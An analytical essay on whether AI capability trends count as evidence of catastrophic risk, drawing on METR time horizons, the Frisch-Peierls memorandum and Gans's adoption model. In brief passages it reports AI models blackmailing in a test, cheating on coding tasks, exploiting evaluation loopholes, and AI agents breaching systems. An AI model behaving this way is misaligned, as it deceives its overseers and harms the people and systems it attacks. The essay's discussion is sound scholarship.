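# Can measured AI capability trends stand in for demonstrated harm?

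## The demand for demonstrated harm and the reply from measured trends

Public argument about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) often starts by comparing AI with nuclear weapons and pandemics. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside those two dangers. Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman and many other leading figures in the field signed it. But no AI system has caused harm on the scale that nuclear weapons and pandemics have. Two atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. Covid-19 killed 7 million people over three years, according to *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

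Sceptics take the gap as a reason to withhold belief, or at least burdensome action, until there is a demonstration, meaning an observed instance of what they are asked to fear. They do not always specify whether the demonstration should show a mechanism, a capability, a harm, or a harm on a catastrophic scale. One reply is that waiting is unnecessary because researchers already measure what AI systems can do. Those measurements have risen fairly regularly for years, and on this view people can use the trend to anticipate dangerous abilities before anyone suffers from them.

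### What the sceptics ask for

Within weeks of the 2023 statement, David Moschella, a fellow of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), wrote in ITIF's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023) that "the horrors of viruses and atomic bombs are all too real," while many AI risks were still vague and speculative. He went through twelve common fears and argued that most look manageable when considered individually. His case for patience also depended on a forecast that machine intelligence would not surpass human intelligence for a very long time, if ever, leaving plenty of time to choose a path.

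The demand for demonstrated harm is easy to dismiss when it is put as "nobody has died yet", since every kind of disaster has a first case. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a version that is harder to answer. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they grant that by the time concrete evidence of an existential risk exists, it may be too late. But governments must set priorities, and they do not worry much about an alien invasion, which is equally unprecedented. They need some way to decide which unprecedented dangers justify spending and legislation. Probability estimates would work if anyone could check them, but for AI catastrophe, Narayanan and Kapoor write in their book *AI Snake Oil*, "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." Forecasts of human extinction cannot be checked against past cases the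 way a weather forecaster's 30% chance of rain can be checked against thousands of past days.

Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, makes the same complaint more sharply. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, puts the odds that AI will kill everyone at roughly one in four. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", a phrase quoted in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026). *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) criticizes "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI releases biological weapons in 2030 and kills the survivors with drones. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", but he does not claim that AI is harmless, and the headline describes the dangers as real.

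Pinker's further objection applies to extrapolation itself. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. If so, intelligence is not a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. A rising line on a chart would then measure performance on particular tasks.

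The demand for demonstrated harm also rests on the record of failed predictions of catastrophe and on the burden of proof. CSIS lists the age of famine that a magazine announced in 1964, peak oil, and the claim from the early 1970s that the earth could not sustain 4 billion people (it now holds 8 billion). The population forecasts are a particular problem for anyone who reasons from trends, because the growth they started from was real and well measured. On the burden of proof, the philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, examines the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that its defenders have given too little support to their assumptions about growth for such an ambitious claim.

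The demand for demonstrated harm has influenced debate over legislation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects its opponents' statements. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of the mass-casualty kind, and Newsom vetoed the bill, calling for policy based on "empirical evidence and science". The venture capitalist Martin Casado wanted lawmakers to wait until they understood what AI adds to the risks of existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers, with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford as first author, asked for less. They wanted a high standard of evidence where policy is "highly committal", which leaves room for cheap or reversible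 measures based on weaker evidence.

Actual incidents have not settled the question. After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal in 2026, Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, took the breach as proof that the real danger is mundane and that the laboratories' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes it worse. On this reading, the breach is evidence about the risk of intrusions, not about the risk of AI doom.

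### The reply from trends

Part of the reply does not depend on measured trends. After the veto, Newsom asked for expert advice, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) answered the sceptics with their own favourite example, nuclear weapons. It argues that we can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode, so theory and scientific reasoning also count as evidence. The point is sound as far as it goes, but the prediction about nuclear weapons rested on a body of physics. For AI, the nearest available substitute is a set of measurements and their direction.

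Samuel Hammond, chief economist and director of AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, named the two sides in the foundation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (February 2026). He compares the release of ChatGPT in 2022 to the sea drawing back from a beach before a tsunami. Most people have since left the beach, he writes, but many "tsunami optimists" still ignore the official forecasts and expect to ride out the wave in a high-rise. He attributes this to "exponential blindness", a habit of underestimating anything that keeps doubling. His example is a University of Pennsylvania preprint arguing that one closely watched curve of AI progress was about to flatten. On the same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that kept to the old exponential.

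In their ordinary sense, Hammond's two words separate people who accept a danger once they have observed it from people who accept it once a measured curve points to it. The labels are a little unfair to both groups, because both have observations and both draw conclusions that go beyond them. In *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, Eliezer Yudkowsky tells a parable about the spokesperson of a Ponzi scheme who dismisses all theory and points to the record that everyone who invested has got back 144% after two years. The spokesperson is still assuming that the future will resemble the past. A sceptic who infers safety from the absence of an AI catastrophe so far makes the same assumption, as does an enthusiast who extends the line on a graph.

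The graphs in question mostly show one of three quantities.

**Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs, and a larger total usually means a bigger model, more data, or both. Because training compute measures what goes into a model, it doesn't directly measure what the model can do.

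A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. GPQA, for instance, consists of difficult science questions with known answers. Because every model is tested on the same tasks, the scores form a series over time.

A **time horizon** expresses a model's ability as a task length. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, record how long human experts take over a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the length at which that chance equals a chosen figure, usually 50%. Fox explains the procedure in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* and warns that the horizon measures how long the task takes a human, while the model usually works much faster.

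The time horizon is the most quoted of these because it has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, by the philosopher Williams (2026), cites these figures from METR.

The reply draws its force more from the record of the people who believed the graphs than from any single graph. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that the "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the compute and data behind it, had "delivered on their promise". He describes telephoning his colleague Dario at odd hours to say he was worried that Dario kept being right. There is similar evidence from outside the company. Williams recalls that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with a proven record of good predictions) gave a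 2.3% chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did so in July 2025.

Later evidence has also gone against sceptics who asked for a demonstration of capability. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* claimed that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician. Sixteen months later, METR judged that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the current acceleration. METR's judgement answers the demand for demonstrated capability, but it does not show that AI has caused harm.

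### The argument in five premises

Writers who reason from trends rarely state every step between a measured trend and a danger comparable to nuclear war. The full reply has the following steps.

1. Certain measures of AI capability have risen regularly.
2. They will go on rising.
3. At some level, the measured ability amounts to dangerous capability outside the tests, that is, an ability that would let an AI system, or a person using it, cause severe harm if nothing stopped them.
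4. Dangerous capability brings a substantial chance of severe harm.
5. So the trend is evidence of the same standing as a count of existing weapons.

A reader can reject the argument at any of these steps. One may accept the whole record of rising scores but expect it to level out next year. Another may expect scores to climb indefinitely but doubt that success on well-specified problems carries over to making a pathogen in a real laboratory. A third may accept that the ability is real but trust safeguards, policing and the ordinary difficulty of doing large-scale harm to prevent it.

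Unlike the earlier premises, premise 5 is about evidence rather than AI. A warhead count is an estimate of how many nuclear weapons a state holds and in what condition. Those weapons already exist when they are counted, and the world has seen what the two used in war did. An extrapolated trend refers to abilities that may not exist yet. Anyone who asserts premise 5 holds that this difference does not affect how much weight the evidence should get, and someone could accept premises 1 to 4 and still reject that claim.

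AI companies already use the early part of this reasoning. In April 2025, OpenAI reported in the safety document for its o3 and o4-mini models that, according to several biology tests, its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In a passage quoted by Bommasani and colleagues, the company wrote, "We expect current trends of rapidly increasing capability to continue," and said it expected models to cross its own high-risk threshold in the near future. OpenAI moved from a measured rise to an extrapolation and a claim about danger outside the test, but in that passage it drew no conclusion about the likelihood of a catastrophe or about nuclear weapons.

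### The weak version and the strong version

The appeal to trends has a weak and a strong version. On the weak version, trends justify preparation because they make dangerous capability likely enough, and soon enough, that governments and companies should get ready before a demonstration. On the strong version, trends replace demonstration, because the curve is itself the evidence the sceptic asked for, on a par with what we have for nuclear weapons. Only the strong version needs premise 5.

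Defenders of the weak version are more cautious. Bommasani and colleagues borrow the term "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report to describe the risk that early measures may prove unnecessary while later ones may be ineffective. They recommend policies that produce more evidence, such as disclosure rules and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues also want regulators to begin with rules that help them find and study risks. Fox advises policymakers to pay more attention to the slope of the METR curve than to its latest point. Williams doubts that superintelligence is imminent and repeats the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He still thinks that the believers are right about the direction, even if they are wrong about speed and scale, and that the chance of their being wholly right should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

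Alexander makes the boldest current argument from trends in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He writes that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. "My argument requires nothing more complicated or philosophically dubious than this." He concedes that the curve will eventually flatten, but replies that nobody has a compelling reason to think it will do so just below human level. Hammond's tsunami analogy leans the same way, since it gives the projected curve the authority of an official warning, which sensible people obey before the water arrives.

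Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace this confidence back to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general law of acceleration and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge claimed in 1983 that the coming "singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, was more certain than the technical process that would produce it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil treated accelerating returns as a law of the universe. Fisher and Severini class Vinge and Kurzweil as "strong transformationalists", who see the transformation of society as inevitable. "Weak" ones include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2009 made it conditional on present trends continuing and superintelligence being technically feasible.

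Their division resembles the one between the weak and strong versions here, but it concerns how certain the transformation is and leaves open whether it will be good or bad. Kurzweil, for example, looks forward to it. Alexander's argument from GPT-3 to GPT-9 doesn't establish premise 5 by itself, because it ends with a machine cleverer than people and the harm still has to be argued for. Alexander and Hammond come closest to holding the strong version, but it would be unfair to attribute all of it to either of them.

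The two sides can be surprisingly close on policy. Robbins, who read the whole exchange between Pinker and Alexander, observes that both think AI is dangerous and want it regulated, and neither wants it banned. A sceptic who reserves the high standard of evidence for highly committal policy can accept most of what the weak version recommends. To accept the strong version, that sceptic would have to treat a projected capability like a missile already in a silo.

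## What a demonstration shows and what waiting for one costs

Someone who asks for a demonstration of AI danger could be asking for any of four things.

1. A demonstration of a mechanism: researchers observe that the process behind the feared event works, perhaps only on a laboratory bench.
2. A demonstration of a capability: a device or system does the dangerous thing under test, and nobody gets hurt.
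3. A demonstration of a harm: the thing damages people, property or institutions outside any test.
4. A demonstration of a harm on a catastrophic scale: the damage is as large as the warnings said it could be.

With the atomic bomb, demonstrations of a mechanism, a capability and harm came in that order. Soon after the discovery of fission in December 1938, the physicist Otto Frisch demonstrated the mechanism by running the first experiment meant to produce fission deliberately. The Trinity test of 16 July 1945 demonstrated the capability. Anyone who had waited for that test before preparing for a bomb would have had three weeks before the harm at Hiroshima.

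The evidence of harm from AI varies by risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, treats AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well-documented harms, although systematic data on their frequency remain limited. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons, but the tests did not show that the models had this capability. No AI system has yet demonstrably caused harm on a catastrophic scale.

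A demand for "demonstration" therefore means little until the sceptic says which kind is meant. When Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress complained of "little scientific evidence of harm" of the mass-casualty kind, they could have meant that no laboratory had shown how a model would add to the danger, or that no such disaster had happened. Researchers can look for the first kind of evidence, but the second can't exist until a disaster happens.

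### An argument made before any bomb existed

In March 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working at the University of Birmingham, asked the British authorities to act before anyone had demonstrated the capability they feared. Their short paper, *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940), described what they called a "super-bomb". They admitted that their conclusions did not rest on direct experiments, "since nobody has ever built a super-bomb yet", but said the conclusions rested mostly on facts that nuclear physics had safely established.

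When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases a great deal of energy and, on the best measurements of the time, about 2.3 neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In natural uranium this chain reaction dies out, because the common isotope, uranium-238, absorbs too many neutrons. In a lump of the rare isotope uranium-235 above a certain size, fission would create neutrons faster than they could escape through the surface, and the lump would explode. Frisch and Peierls calculated this critical radius as 0.8 times the average distance a neutron travels before hitting a nucleus. They took that distance to be 2.6 centimetres, which gave a radius of 2.1 centimetres and a critical mass of 600 grams.

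The true figure is about 46 kilograms, roughly 77 times as much. In *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025), the physicist Cameron Reed traces the error to the fission cross-section, a measure of how readily a passing neutron splits a nucleus. Frisch and Peierls assumed a value of 10 barns, the unit for cross-sections. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) recounts that James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, realised this was much larger than the value Merle Tuve had measured in the United States. Frisch and Peierls seem not to have known of Tuve's result. Because the mass depends on the cube of the radius, a radius too small by a factor of about four was enough to cause the error.

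Frisch and Peierls also underestimated the labour. They thought an isotope separation plant could be small enough to avoid attracting attention, and that separating enough uranium would take several months at best. The gaseous diffusion plant that the Manhattan Project built in Tennessee in 1944 was the largest building in the world. According to *Neutronics Calculation Advances at Los Alamos* (2021), the MAUD committee, which took up their idea in Britain, raised the critical mass estimate to 10 kilograms and expected a weapon in about two years. That estimate was still less than a quarter of the true mass, and the first test came four years after the committee's report. *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021) gives Frisch and Peierls's yield estimate as 10 kilotons, which is reasonable for a first bomb, but they had calculated it for a bare sphere of 4.7 kilograms,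 which would not have exploded.

Most of the rest was right. Frisch and Peierls saw that the bomb needed fast neutrons and nearly pure uranium-235, that its makers should keep the material in two pieces and bring them together at the last moment, that one explosion could destroy the centre of a city, and that the wind would carry lethal radioactivity for miles. Reed concludes in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) that their critical mass was "far too low" but their analysis was "fundamentally sound". Their conclusion held despite the error because an aircraft can carry the actual 46 kilograms of uranium about as easily as the estimated 600 grams. If the critical mass had been 46 tonnes, the same physics would not have led to a practical weapon.

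Frisch and Peierls had no trend to extrapolate, since a chart of the power of explosives up to 1940 would have given no hint of the atomic bomb. They argued from a mechanism that physicists had partly observed, and used theory to fill the remaining gap, the behaviour of uranium-235 under fast neutrons. They could also tell from the mechanism where they might be wrong. They singled out the critical size as uncertain and pointed out that separating a small amount of uranium-235 would settle it.

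So the memorandum is a counterexample to the general claim that a government should never act on an undemonstrated danger, but it is weaker support for arguments from AI trends. For some AI dangers the mechanism is clear. A program that finds unknown flaws in software can help attackers as well as the people who fix them, and the open question is how good the program is. For an AI system that escapes control and turns on people, the mechanism itself is in dispute. Peierls's formula gave a critical mass from neutron data, but no one has a theory that derives from training compute the level at which a model becomes dangerous. The AI trends are observed regularities, and no one can tell from them alone under what conditions they will stop.

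Extrapolation does tolerate large errors about the threshold for danger. Suppose a dangerous task turned out to need a time horizon 77 times longer than forecasters had assumed, an error as large as the one in the memorandum. That is a little over six doublings, so the danger would arrive less than four years late if the horizon doubled every seven months, and about two years late if it doubled every four. This reasoning assumes that the growth continues and that the horizon tracks the danger at all, and the example of the uranium bomb supports neither assumption.

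The memorandum also shows that people can understand how a weapon would work and still know little about what an enemy is doing. Germany never built the weapon, but Frisch and Peierls thought it quite conceivable that the Germans were developing it, and equally possible that nobody in Germany had thought of it.

### The case for waiting

Early action can also do damage. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives an example from the 1990s, when the US government restricted the export of encryption software and proposed compulsory back doors, arguing that encryption would help criminals. It also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and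 commerce. Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out precaution, but they hold that a restriction based on anticipated harm needs a stronger justification than one based on demonstrated harm, and a stronger one still where a less restrictive remedy exists.

The economist Joshua Gans (2024) modeled the case for waiting in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He was answering two proposals for delay. A 2023 open letter called on laboratories to pause training their most powerful AI models for at least six months, and *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) used an economic model to recommend gradual adoption while society learns about the risks.

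Gans imagines a planner who chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b*. With probability *μ* the technology is harmful, and each unit then also does damage *d*. Because *d* is larger than *b*, a planner who knew of the harm would not adopt. The planner values the second period at a fraction *δ* of the first. The key assumption is that, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the rate of adoption in that period. The planner therefore learns nothing without some adoption, and is certain to learn whether AI is harmful if adoption is full.

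Without learning, the planner would adopt only if *μ* were below *b*/*d*. Learning changes the sum. If adoption is reversible, a planner who adopts fully in the first period expects *b* − *μd* at once. In the second period the planner keeps the benefit if AI has proved safe and drops it at no further cost if it has not, which adds *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*. Full adoption therefore pays whenever

*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*).

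(The 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in its proof give a plus.) If damage is three times the benefit and *δ* is 0.9, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt at any probability of harm below 33%. A planner who learns by adopting, and can reverse the decision, should adopt at any probability up to 49%. In this model, a planner who is waiting for evidence should adopt quickly, because adoption produces the evidence.

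The result depends mostly on reversibility. If the planner can never adopt less in the second period than in the first, a discovery of harm comes too late to reverse the first period's adoption, and with the same numbers immediate full adoption is worthwhile only below 21%. Above that, the planner should adopt partially, as a kind of experiment that risks some harm, and above a further limit should not adopt at all. The result also depends on where learning takes place. If a laboratory could discover the harm without any adoption, as Acemoglu and Lensman in effect assume, the planner would have no reason to adopt in order to learn, and irreversibility would favour delay whenever the planner was inclined to adopt.

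This is a clear account of when waiting makes sense, and it fits the harms Gans had in mind (job losses, misinformation and attacks on computer systems), but it fits catastrophe badly. If the damage is a thousand times the benefit, even a reversible technology has to be less than 0.2% likely to be harmful for adoption to be worthwhile. In the model, the planner also learns by suffering damage in proportion to adoption, so a small trial can do only small damage. One release of a pathogen would break that assumption, and extinction would leave no second period in which to use the lesson. The model is also about the use of AI, whereas a laboratory can demonstrate a mechanism or a capability before the public uses the system.

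In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) wrote that AI's unintended consequences would probably be difficult to reverse. He recommended small-scale experiments over a pause, which is close to what his irreversible case implies.

After OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Gans (2026) judged that the evidence he had wanted to wait for had arrived. In *It's worse*, dated 30 August 2026, he wrote that it had come much faster than he had imagined and had left no good options for dealing with it.

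### The case against waiting

Opponents of waiting predict that good options will be lacking once the evidence is in. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting too early and acting too late the "evidence dilemma". They say it arises because AI systems gain abilities rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. They add that early action can entrench measures that do not work.

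In their report, Bengio and colleagues present the dilemma as two-sided and recommend no particular policy. It becomes an argument against waiting only when combined with the claim that the response will take longer than the interval between the demonstration and the catastrophe. Frisch and Peierls made that claim explicitly, arguing that separating the uranium would take months at best, so it would be too late to start once Britain knew that Germany had a bomb. The same reasoning supports early work on anything slow to build, such as vaccine capacity or a competent inspectorate, but gives much less reason for early work on a rule that a legislature could pass in a week.

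The risk of waiting also depends on how fast AI progresses. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. A slowdown would leave time to gather evidence, so waiting would carry little risk, whereas an acceleration would shorten the warning that any demonstration gives. Someone who cites the evidence dilemma against waiting therefore relies on a forecast of the trend, which a sceptic may not share.

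A sceptic who will accept only a clean laboratory demonstration of a dangerous ability may not get one even if the ability is there. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

### Whether "speculative" risks belong in a class of their own

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments must act under uncertainty, but they distinguish speculative risks from other uncertain ones. They call a risk speculative when we do not know whether its true value is zero and further research could tell us. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, but it was either on course or not, and further measurement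 settled the matter. Nuclear war is not a speculative risk under this definition. When an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war over the next decade at 10%, the number mostly reflects events that have not happened yet, and more observation is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty.

Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions with disastrous results, as a speculative risk. They think the stories about it depend on doubtful assumptions. In the best-known one, a machine told to make paperclips takes over the world to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system that took instructions so literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They treat misuse differently, and call the risk of bioweapons real. Because they distrust probability estimates of AI catastrophe,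 they recommend research to reduce the uncertainty, and resilience, meaning steps taken now to limit the damage from whatever happens.

*AI going rogue* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) goes further and argues that speculation about existential risk hinders regulation of the harms AI already causes. It calls for attention to shift from the worst imaginable outcome to how institutions actually embed AI.

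The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", replied to Narayanan and Kapoor at length in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its first objection is that the line between speculative and other risks is incoherent, because forecasters cannot attach an objective number to nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters have differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in one. A being with complete foreknowledge would put both nuclear war and AI catastrophe at either 0% or 100%. The group concedes that the AI risk is harder to estimate, but argues that the difference is one of degree.

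I think this objection only partly succeeds. Without the being who knows the future, it shows that estimates of nuclear risk are poor, which Narayanan and Kapoor can accept.

There is still a difference between a fact already fixed, such as whether an asteroid will hit Earth, and a choice not yet made. But AI catastrophe is a poor match for the asteroid, because much depends on what companies and governments have yet to decide. The asteroid is also a poor precedent for setting speculative risks aside, since astronomers responded to a 2% chance of impact by taking measurements at once.

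The second objection is that the category would be dangerous even if it were coherent. The AI Futures Project cites a column from 3 March 2020 in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extended the curve of cases and expected a pandemic, and they were right. "Base-raters" thought that the world rarely changes so fast and that extending the curve relied on unproven assumptions, such as equally rapid spread outside China. The group anticipates the complaint that it has picked a convenient example and ignored false alarms such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. It replies that it asks only for the best available judgement, and that being very unsure about a danger does not justify acting as if safety were certain.

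That answer is fair, but the coronavirus is a weaker parallel than it looks. The growthers were extending a count of infections, which were themselves the harm. They also knew the mechanism, and earlier pandemics had shown what it could do. A chart of AI scores shows success at tasks, and a forecaster has to argue separately that this success could lead to harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold only part of the position that the AI Futures Project criticizes. The project acknowledges that it is only inferring a recommendation to neglect speculative risks, while Narayanan and Kapoor call for more research on risks, early warning systems and incident reporting.

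### Whether a forecast of doom can fail

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, have a different complaint. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that AI trained by present methods will acquire alien preferences and kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about existing AI systems. They agree that asking to see a hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable, but write that without such predictions the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable".

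Barnett and colleagues want a demonstration of the mechanism. Yudkowsky and Soares offer some candidates, including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that such conduct is rare and looks human, whereas the theory predicted something alien. They also object to the claim that a model's friendliness tells us little about its motives because its makers trained it to seem friendly. They argue that, by that standard, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

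The objection is strong against a theory that fits any observation, but it does not show that the opposite theory is better tested. If one person expects powerful AI to turn on us and another expects it to remain obedient, and both expect weaker AI to behave well, today's good behaviour is not evidence for one view over the other. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI will pass through many intermediate stages, strong enough to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, so problems will appear while people can still correct them, but this is a prediction that could fail.

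Forecasts of capability are much easier to refute than forecasts of motive, provided that the forecaster names a quantity, a rate and a date. If time horizons double every seven months, they should more than triple in a year and grow about elevenfold in two. If they only doubled in two years while companies kept increasing training compute, that would count heavily against the projection. Growth much faster than projected would too, and a forecaster who projected the seven-month rate forward in 2024 has already been wrong in this way, which sceptics did not expect. One disappointing release is poor evidence either way. In a guide published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had persuaded people of their view, since it had never depended on AI progress stalling. Scott Alexander's argument that some later GPT will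 surpass humans gives no date, so no delay could refute it.

A capability forecast can pass these tests without showing that harm will follow. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of "AI 2027", tried to describe the world up to 2026. They call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but its predictions about social effects were wrong overall even in direction, as Kokotajlo conceded. The steps from test scores to dangerous ability and from ability to harm need separate evidence. If scores kept rising while people with AI help did no better at a dangerous task than people without it, the scores would be a poor guide to danger. If models with a proven dangerous ability were widely available for years with weak safeguards, and serious incidents did not increase, that would be evidence against the step from ability to harm. The absence of a catastrophe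 so far is only weak evidence against a forecaster who expected none at present levels of capability.

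## How compute, benchmark and task-length trends are measured

The first premise of the reply from trends is that certain measures of AI capability have risen regularly. Hardly anyone disputes this, but people do argue about how precisely researchers can place a model on a chart's vertical axis and what a distance along that axis means. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, has compared METR's chart of time horizons to the Keeling Curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that did much to put climate change on the political agenda. The comparison slightly overstates the chart's reliability. An instrument can measure carbon dioxide directly, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and better statistics can change it.

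### Training compute

Developers now rarely publish how much compute they used to train their leading models, so outsiders usually have to estimate it. They can do this if they know the model's size and the amount of training data. In the standard design, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable internal numbers) for each token of data (a word or piece of a word). OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, so training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or roughly 3 × 10²³.

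When a model's size is secret, analysts estimate its training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the length of the training run, and the fraction of top speed actually reached. Ten thousand chips capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 100 days at 40% of top speed, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Analysts usually guess the fraction, and one who assumes 40% when the actual figure is 30% will overestimate the total by a third.

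Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of training compute estimates, calculated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or doubled every five to six months. Errors in the estimates for single models hardly affect this growth rate, because growth of 4.5 times a year multiplies compute more than three million times in a decade. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two moves a model by about half a year on the trend line.

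Compute is therefore the best measured of the three quantities, but the measurement leaves out how well developers use it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes overall capability as "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and model designs. If a new training method gets the same result from a third of the operations, the same training compute yields three times the effective compute. Researchers can't calculate effective compute from a list of hardware, so they have to infer it from how well models perform on tests.

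### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmark scores cannot go above 100%, so the curve for any one benchmark eventually flattens, whether or not AI progress has slowed. When GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, appeared in 2023, GPT-4 answered 39% of them correctly, while guessing would score 25%. Two years later the best models answered more than 90% correctly. A benchmark is saturated when strong models get nearly everything right, as they do on GPQA. Some of the remaining "errors" are faults in the questions, and a large gain in ability may add only a point or two. Researchers then write a harder test, on which scores start low again, so neither test's chart shows the long-run trend.

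Epoch AI's solution is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a capability index that puts many benchmarks on one scale. Anson Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* in November 2025. It borrows from item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer then looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores through the equation

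expected score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score σ(0), or 50%.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a new model scores 50% on a hard one, but nobody has tested both models on the same benchmark. An intermediate model scored 90% on the easy test and 10% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the 90% score puts the intermediate model 2.2 units above the easy test's difficulty, because σ(2.2) is about 0.9, and the 10% score puts it 2.2 units below the hard test's difficulty. The hard test is therefore 4.4 units more difficult than the easy one. Since a score of 50% means a model's capability equals the test's difficulty, the new model is also 4.4 units above the old one. With enough overlaps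 like this, the index can continue across a series of saturated benchmarks without a break.

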